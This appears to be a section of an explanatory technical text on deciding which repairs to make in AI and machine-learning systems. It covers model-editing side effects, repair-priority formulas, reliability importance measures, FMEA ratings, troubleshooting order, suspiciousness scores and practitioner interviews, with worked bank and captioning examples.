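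Some side effects appear only when an edit is too strong. In *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization*, suppressing the misleading feature helped the worst-performing group at first, but beyond a certain point a different group became the worst because that group relied more on the feature. COAR's repair for CelebA raised the worst group's accuracy by 38 points but lowered overall accuracy by 5%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the user values equal performance across groups.

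An edit to one fact should leave similar facts unchanged. If an edit makes a model place Paris in another country, the model should still place Marseille in France, so Hase and colleagues also scored edits by their effect on similar subjects. Boglioni and colleagues found that the editing method AlphaEdit couldn't separate records with a similar structure. Stronger settings erased the details it was supposed to keep almost as fast as those it was supposed to erase.

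More precise localisation can't fully prevent an edit from damaging knowledge the model should keep if the same weights also store the knowledge being removed. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) kept the data and the unlearning methods the same and varied only the model. With all three methods tested, models that stored the two kinds of knowledge more separately achieved a better balance between forgetting and keeping. Some of the damage from an edit therefore depends on how the model was built.

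### Testing a location against alternatives

An engineer who wants to know whether a located component is really a better place to intervene has to edit other places too. The studies above suggest a procedure:

1. Before choosing a location, collect the cases that the edit should change, reworded versions of them, similar cases that it should leave alone, and a sample of ordinary ones.
2. Choose rival locations. These should include the usual default, such as an early-to-middle layer for facts, and random sets with the same number and kinds of components.
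3. Look for the best edit at each location, with the same data and computing time, so that a crude edit doesn't favour the located components.
4. Compare the edits on cases that played no part in choosing the locations or fitting the edits. Report the side effects alongside the intended change.
5. If the aim is to erase information, train the edited models briefly on related material and try to recover it.

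If the located set is no better than 19 random sets, it still has a 1 in 20 chance of coming first. Fitting 20 edits can take a lot of compute, so it makes sense to start with the default location and a few random sets. If one of them matches the located set, the claim that the location is special is already doubtful.

The edit may still be a good repair. The engineer can then choose whichever location causes the fewest side effects, and has little reason to run a more precise search.

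## Ranking repairs under cost and uncertainty

A team usually knows of more worthwhile repairs than it has time to make. Knowing what each repair would gain is not enough to choose between them, because a repair with a large gain may take months, and some repairs fail. One rule that covers these points is

priority = (p × F × S × R − H) / C

where

- F is how often the failure occurs, for example per month
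- S is how much harm one failure does, including harm that builds up before anyone notices
- R is the fraction of these failures that the repair would prevent if it worked
- p is the probability that it works
- H is the expected harm from new failures that the repair would cause
- C is the cost of the repair, in money or working time.

At the bank, suppose wrong debts cause 40 wrongful refusals a month, each costing £500 in lost business. A stricter matching rule in the lookup tool would take three weeks to build and has an 80% chance of working. If it works, it would prevent three quarters of these refusals. The bank also expects the rule to cause two new wrongful refusals a month, which would cost £1,000. The repair's priority is therefore (0.8 × 40 × £500 × 0.75 − £1,000) / 3, or about £3,670 a month for each week of work.

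If a team measures a repair's value on ordinary inputs, the result already includes how often the failure occurs, how much of it the repair prevents, and the repair's side effects. Multiplying that value by the failure's frequency would count frequency twice. The team still has to consider how severe the failure is, how likely the repair is to succeed, and what it costs.

The captioning study by Nushi and colleagues supplies gains for three repairs. With invented costs, the ranking changes:

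| Component | Gain in points | Cost in weeks | Gain per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker | 15.8 | 4 | 3.95 |
| Visual detector | 10.2 | 2 | 5.10 |
| Language model | 1.5 | 1 | 1.50 |

The detector moves narrowly into first place. The reranker would be first again if fixing it took less than 3.1 weeks, or if the team gave that fix a 90% chance of success and the detector fix only 60%.

Ranking repairs by gain per week gives the best order when the team will eventually make all of them and the gains simply add up. If the team builds the detector first, users get its 10.2-point gain during the four weeks spent on the reranker, whereas the reverse order gives them 15.8 points for only the two weeks spent on the detector. A fixed deadline can reverse the choice, because in four weeks the team could either finish the reranker and gain 15.8 points or finish the detector and the language model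 and gain about 11.7.

Measuring the gains also costs money. Nushi and colleagues spent $1,850 to simulate and evaluate all the repairs together, including $900 on correcting the language model, where the potential gain was smallest. A small pilot for each component would have been a cheap way to find out where a full test was worthwhile.

### Importance measures from reliability engineering

Reliability engineers have ranked the parts of hazardous systems for decades, using different measures for different decisions. Haugen and Rausand define the main ones in *Importance of Basic Events*. Let Q be the probability that the system fails, Q(i fails) be that probability when part i is certain to fail, and Q(i works) be that probability when part i is certain to work.

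- Birnbaum's measure is Q(i fails) − Q(i works), the amount by which the system's fate depends on the part.
- Risk achievement worth is Q(i fails) / Q, the factor by which system failures would multiply if the part never worked.
- Risk reduction worth is Q / Q(i works), the factor by which they would shrink if the part always worked.
- The Fussell–Vesely measure uses minimal cut sets, the smallest groups of parts whose joint failure brings the system down. It is the probability, given that the system has failed, that at least one cut set containing the part has failed.

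An example system has one data source, which fails in a given run with probability 0.001, and two redundant checkers, which each fail with probability 0.1. The failures are independent, and the run fails if the source fails or if both checkers do. The probability that a run fails is therefore Q = 1 − 0.999 × 0.99 = 0.01099, or 1,099 failures in 100,000 runs on average.

| | Data source | Either checker |
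|---|---|---|
| Failures per 100,000 runs if it never works | 100,000 | 10,090 |
| Failures per 100,000 runs if it always works | 1,000 | 100 |
| Birnbaum's measure | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Risk achievement worth | 91 | 9.2 |
| Risk reduction worth | 1.1 | 11 |
| Fussell–Vesely | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Failures that a perfect version would prevent | 99 | 999 |

Losing the source multiplies system failures by 91, while losing a checker multiplies them by 9. But perfecting one checker prevents about ten times as many failures as perfecting the source, because the source hardly ever fails. Risk achievement worth, like a removal effect, compares the present part with a broken one, while risk reduction worth compares it with a perfect one. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) recommends the first for deciding which parts need careful maintenance and the second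 for deciding which to improve. An engineer with these figures should therefore maintain the source carefully and improve a checker.

Birnbaum's measure does not depend on how often the part itself fails, which Haugen and Rausand note as a possible weakness. Multiplying the measure by the part's failure probability gives the gain from a perfect repair, and multiplying it by a smaller reduction in that probability gives the gain from an imperfect one, which is often more useful to know. Halving one checker's failure rate would still prevent about 500 failures, five times as many as a perfect source would.

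The Fussell–Vesely values add up to 1.91 because each joint failure of the two checkers is counted in full for both. Perfecting one checker would prevent all of these joint failures, so perfecting the other as well would prevent no more. Attributable fractions in epidemiology can add up to more than 100% for the same reason.

Any gap in the underlying model also carries over to these measures. The US Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, in *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), warned that leaving out fires or human error distorts the results, and that a group of parts can matter even if no single part does. It also objected that the cut-offs for "high" importance are arbitrary. One rule in use at the time required a Fussell–Vesely value above 0.005 and a risk achievement worth above 2. The source and the checkers would all meet it, so it would not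 help in choosing between them. Where possible, the committee preferred to calculate how each option changes the total risk, which amounts to measuring its repair value.

### Multiplying ratings

Many teams have no failure probabilities and use ratings instead. In failure mode and effects analysis, a team lists the ways a product could fail and rates each from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood, and difficulty of detection. The team multiplies the three ratings to get a risk priority number for each failure, then works on the failure with the highest number first.

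Wheeler (2011), in *Problems With Risk Priority Numbers*, calls the product of the ratings nonsense because the ratings only put things in order. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, so the product has no definite meaning. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* makes the same objection to the method's use in health care. Wheeler also shows that the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings produce only 120 different numbers. Fifteen combinations score 360, including a hazardous fault that strikes without warning and a flaw in a car's fit and finish, each affecting about one vehicle in three. The two tie because inspectors are more likely to catch the hazardous fault before production.

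The bank can see how multiplying ratings distorts its ranking by comparing the ratings with actual costs and frequencies. Suppose one fault has a severity of 8 and a likelihood of 2, another has a severity of 4 and a likelihood of 5, and both are equally hard to detect. Multiplying severity by likelihood ranks the milder fault first, with a score of 20 against 16. But if the severe fault costs £50,000 once in 10,000 applications and the milder one costs £100 once in 400, the expected losses are £5 and £0.25 per application, which makes the severe fault 20 times as expensive.

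The calculation should include difficulty of detection, but a ten-point scale can badly understate it. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) studied 150 incidents in systems with several AI components. People took an average of 12 minutes to notice crashes, but 4.2 days to notice failures in which the system kept running and gave worse answers. If harm accumulates at a steady rate until someone notices, slow detection alone multiplies it by about 500.

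Wheeler instead rates each aspect from 1 to 5 and writes the ratings side by side as a three-digit code, with severity first. This preserves the order of the ratings and always ranks a hazard above a cosmetic flaw. However, it also ranks a very rare fault of severity 5 above a constant one of severity 4, which may be wrong. According to Sensemore's *FMEA RPN calculator*, a newer handbook for the car industry replaces the product with a lookup table based on all three ratings. None of these schemes includes the cost of a repair or its chance of success, so they can rank problems but not repairs.

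### Finding the cause of one failure at the lowest cost

Sometimes the aim is to get one broken system working again, and the engineer doesn't yet know which part is at fault. For this problem, Breese and Heckerman (1996), in *Decision-Theoretic Troubleshooting*, use the rule of repairing parts in descending order of pᵢ/Cᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability that repairing part i will fix the system and Cᵢ is the cost of trying. The expected cost of trying the parts in a given order is

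C₁ + (1 − p₁)C₂ + (1 − p₁ − p₂)C₃ + …

because the engineer pays for each attempt only if the earlier ones failed. Swapping two neighbours in the list shows why the rule works. Trying A before B saves the cost of B whenever A is the culprit, while the opposite order saves the cost of A whenever B is. A should therefore go first if p_A × C_B is greater than p_B × C_A, which is the same as p_A/C_A being greater than p_B/C_B.

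| Possible culprit | Probability | Hours to repair | Probability per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document reader | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Lookup tool | 0.6 | 4 | 0.15 |
| Scoring model | 0.1 | 5 | 0.02 |

Following the rule takes 1 + 0.7 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 4.3 hours on average. Starting with the lookup tool, the most likely cause, takes 4.9 hours.

Making an observation before the next repair can reduce the expected total time. Suppose the bank could find out whether the lookup tool was at fault by spending half an hour comparing the debts on file with the credit agency's records. If the tool was at fault, the repair takes 4 hours. If not, trying the reader and then the model takes an average of 2.25 hours. The expected total is 0.5 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2.25 = 3.8 hours, so the bank should make the comparison first. Breese and Heckerman's method evaluates every available observation this way, carries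 out the best action, updates the probabilities and repeats the process. *Integrating Learning from Examples into the Search for Diagnostic Policies* (2011) explains that the method considers only one observation at a time, so it can miss two that are useful only together.

The repair order is optimal only under certain assumptions, and AI systems often break them:

- Exactly one part is at fault. Breese and Heckerman defend this on the grounds that two parts of a device rarely fail at once. On the original refused application, an engineer who assumed this would correct the income, see another refusal and wrongly clear the document reader. Watching the score instead of the decision avoids this mistake.
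- The engineer can tell whether a repair worked. With a language model in the system, one successful rerun is weak evidence.
- Costs don't depend on earlier steps. In practice, once someone has built a test set for one component, testing the next is often cheaper.

A repair can also make earlier observations out of date. Breese and Heckerman give the example of a printer icon that is grey when the network is down. After someone reconnects the network, the old observation no longer describes the icon, but it is still evidence of how the icon responds to the network. They therefore use two linked copies of the model, one for before the repair and one for after, with the same underlying mechanisms in both.

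### Suspiciousness scores

Where do the probabilities come from? Software engineers have a quick substitute that needs only a record of which parts took part in which runs. The Ochiai score, one of several such formulas, is

failed runs that used the part / √(all failed runs × all runs that used the part)

It ranges from 0 to 1 and reaches 1 only if the part appears in every failed run and in no successful one. Take an agent with 20 failed runs and 80 successful ones:

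| Tool | Failed runs that used it | Successful runs that used it | Ochiai score |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDF reader | 16 | 9 | 0.72 |
| Web search | 20 | 80 | 0.45 |
| Calculator | 4 | 0 | 0.45 |

The PDF reader is a sensible place to start looking. But web search, which every run uses, gets the same score as a calculator used only in failed runs. The formula is useful only when runs use different components. In a fixed pipeline like the bank's, every run uses every component, so they all get the same score.

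*Who is Introducing the Failure?* tested Ochiai on the 184 failed runs in Who&When, using 20 reruns of each task to supply the counts. Ochiai identified the right agent in 54% of cases and the right action in 22%, compared with 24% and 14% for random choice. A formula adapted to agents, which also accounts for repeated actions, raised accuracy on actions to 29%. Another standard formula, Tarantula, identified the right action in only 2% of cases, mainly because it doesn't work when no rerun succeeds. Each diagnosis took an average of 105 minutes, most of it spent on reruns and on turning their logs into comparable actions.

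*SkillSmith* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that improves an agent's tools and its skills, which are written instructions for particular kinds of work. The system ranks tools and skills by Ochiai score and runs counterfactual checks on the highest-ranked ones before proposing a repair. It accepts a change only if tests show no regression, and among acceptable changes it prefers those with a larger gain after subtracting a penalty for any extra text the agent would have to read. This is close to the ranking rule above.

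A skill with a high score may only tend to appear in hard tasks rather than cause failures. To tell the difference, Wei and colleagues switch skills off at random during training, which also lets them estimate whether two skills interfere with each other. With a 122-billion-parameter model, the full system scored 41.4% on a benchmark of long agent tasks, compared with 34.6% when it could change only skills and not tools. Without a record of failed changes, the proportion of tasks that got worse after an update rose from 2.1% to 7.6%. Wei and colleagues did not test the system without the Ochiai ranking, so these results don't show how much the ranking contributed.

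*SkillNEO* (2026), another method for improving agents' skills, uses a stricter filter. It instructs its diagnostic model to accept a cause of failure only if that cause is absent from successful runs or the agent visibly overcame it there. This guards well against blaming frequent but harmless errors, like the misspelt employer's name in the bank's files, but it may also reject real causes that raise the chance of failure without guaranteeing it. For example, a wrong debt figure does no visible harm to an applicant with a very high income, but it is still worth correcting.

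### When repairs interact

A team that works down a ranked list assumes that each repair keeps its value whatever else the team does. In the system with two checkers, a list based on single repairs puts both checkers above the source. Once one checker is perfect, though, the source accounts for every remaining failure, so a team following the list would waste its second repair on the other checker.

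The refused loan has the opposite problem because it needs both corrections. If the bank scored the two repairs separately, both would rank at the bottom of the list, and the bank might never try them together. The bank can avoid this by treating the pair as a single repair with its own gain and cost. A long list has too many pairs to test them all, but the team can test only those that affect the same failed runs or involve components that pass data to each other.

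Some repairs must be made together for technical reasons. Wei and colleagues describe a tool that reads the wrong column when a table has merged headings. Three skills had each learned to correct for this error. Repairing the tool is better than maintaining three corrections, but repairing it alone would make all three skills read the wrong column. The team therefore has to change the tool and the skills in one step.

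In the captioning system, repairing the reranker and the language model together would add 18.9 points to the detector's 10.2, but the team can't tell how much each would add without results for pairs of repairs. Nushi and colleagues advise pairing improvements to the detector with a better language model, because the present one often cannot use the corrected words. Improving the language model may therefore add well over 1.5 points once the detector is better. After repairing the detector, the team should measure both remaining repairs again instead of relying on the old table.

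### When the scores are uncertain

The captioning gains come from a sample of 1,000 images. If we treat the ratings before and after each repair as independent samples, each gain has a margin of error of about 4 points. The gain per week is then between 2.9 and 5.0 points for the reranker and between 3.0 and 7.2 for the detector. These ranges are probably too wide, because people rated captions for the same images each time. Still, they overlap so much that the order of the two repairs is in doubt even if the cost estimates are exact.

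Two repairs may not be equally good even if their ranges overlap. A better test is to draw 1,000 images at random from the sample, allowing repeats, calculate both priorities, and repeat this a few thousand times. If the detector ranks first in 90% of the repetitions, the team can reasonably start there. Varying the cost estimates at the same time shows whether they affect the ranking more than sampling error does. If a priority relies on attribution scores, the test should also include retrained models, since correlated features can swap ranks when the model is retrained.

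More measurement is worthwhile only if it could change the decision and costs less than a mistake would. When two repairs are nearly tied, choosing the wrong one loses little, so the team might as well start with the one that is quicker or easier to undo. When failure probabilities are rough guesses, Haugen and Rausand suggest calculating Birnbaum's measure from them, then collecting better data on the parts where it is large. An error of 0.001 in the data source's failure probability changes the calculated failure probability of the system by almost 0.001, while the same error for a checker changes it by only 0.0001.

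When estimates are uncertain, the top-ranked repair is also likely to help less than its test result suggests. If 20 candidates have equal true value, the one that happened to do best in the test will rank first, and its measured gain will be too high. Testing that repair on new cases before committing months of work gives a fairer estimate.

### How practitioners set priorities

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023), in *Faulty or Ready?*, interviewed 18 people who build machine-learning systems in industry and public organisations. They asked each one to decide whether an image model that recognised rooms for blind users was ready for release, and what to improve if it wasn't. Most participants began with the most frequent errors. Two experienced participants began with the rarest, expecting that solving the hard cases would also help with the common ones. None of the 18 had a precise way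 to judge how severe a failure was.

The more experienced participants tried changes to the model's structure and training first, and looked through the images last. They gave practical reasons for this order, so they were informally ranking repairs by cost. Less experienced participants focused on the kind of fault they knew best, usually one in the data. The researchers had planted a serious problem by using training images from the web, which looked nothing like the photographs blind users would take. Ranking by visible error rate will miss hidden problems of this sort, and three quarters of the participants with moderate or high experience considered them only when prompted.

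The most frequent cause of failure may not be the most severe. *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard* (2026) analyses where an AI research agent lost marks on 40 tasks. The most common cause was running short of resources before the last checks and repeated experiments. This affected 16 tasks, but the agent usually missed only one or two items on the marking list as a result. Missing models or datasets caused the largest losses per task, including one task that lost six items because two models were unavailable. Ranking the causes would require the total loss from each, and ranking the repairs would also require evidence of how much each would help. For example, one run stopped early with six items unmet, and its record was not enough to tell whether more steps would have helped.

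Incident counts have the same limitation. Paul and Nandy found that 25% of their 150 incidents began in retrieval, 21% in text generation, 19% in tools, 19% in coordination between components and 16% at the interfaces between them. Retrieval ranks first by count, but the counts don't include severity or the cost of prevention. They also tested countermeasures by injecting faults into a six-component system. Strict checks on data formats eliminated 92% of interface failures, and quality checks between components caught 73% of silent failures, which made up 51% of the incidents. If those rates held in practice, format checks would prevent about 15% of incidents and quality checks would catch about 37%. Quality checks add a median of 120 milliseconds to each request, while format checks add 5 to 15 milliseconds at each interface. The rates come from a single test system, so a team should treat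 them as starting guesses for R in the ranking rule.

Attribution scores play a small part in these decisions. The participants in Balayn and colleagues' study used almost no explanation method except saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model. Some used the maps to look for faults in the data or signs that the model had memorised its training examples. Others used them only as a final check, or to explain the model to clients. One participant stopped looking at the maps once a model reached 99.9% accuracy.

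Few participants tested whether a suspected cause was the real one before acting on it. Most made a correction, retrained the model and looked for an improvement. Only three described a direct test, such as covering everything that wasn't white in a kitchen picture to see whether the model relied on that colour. That test takes one extra run of the model and can rule out a bad repair before retraining.
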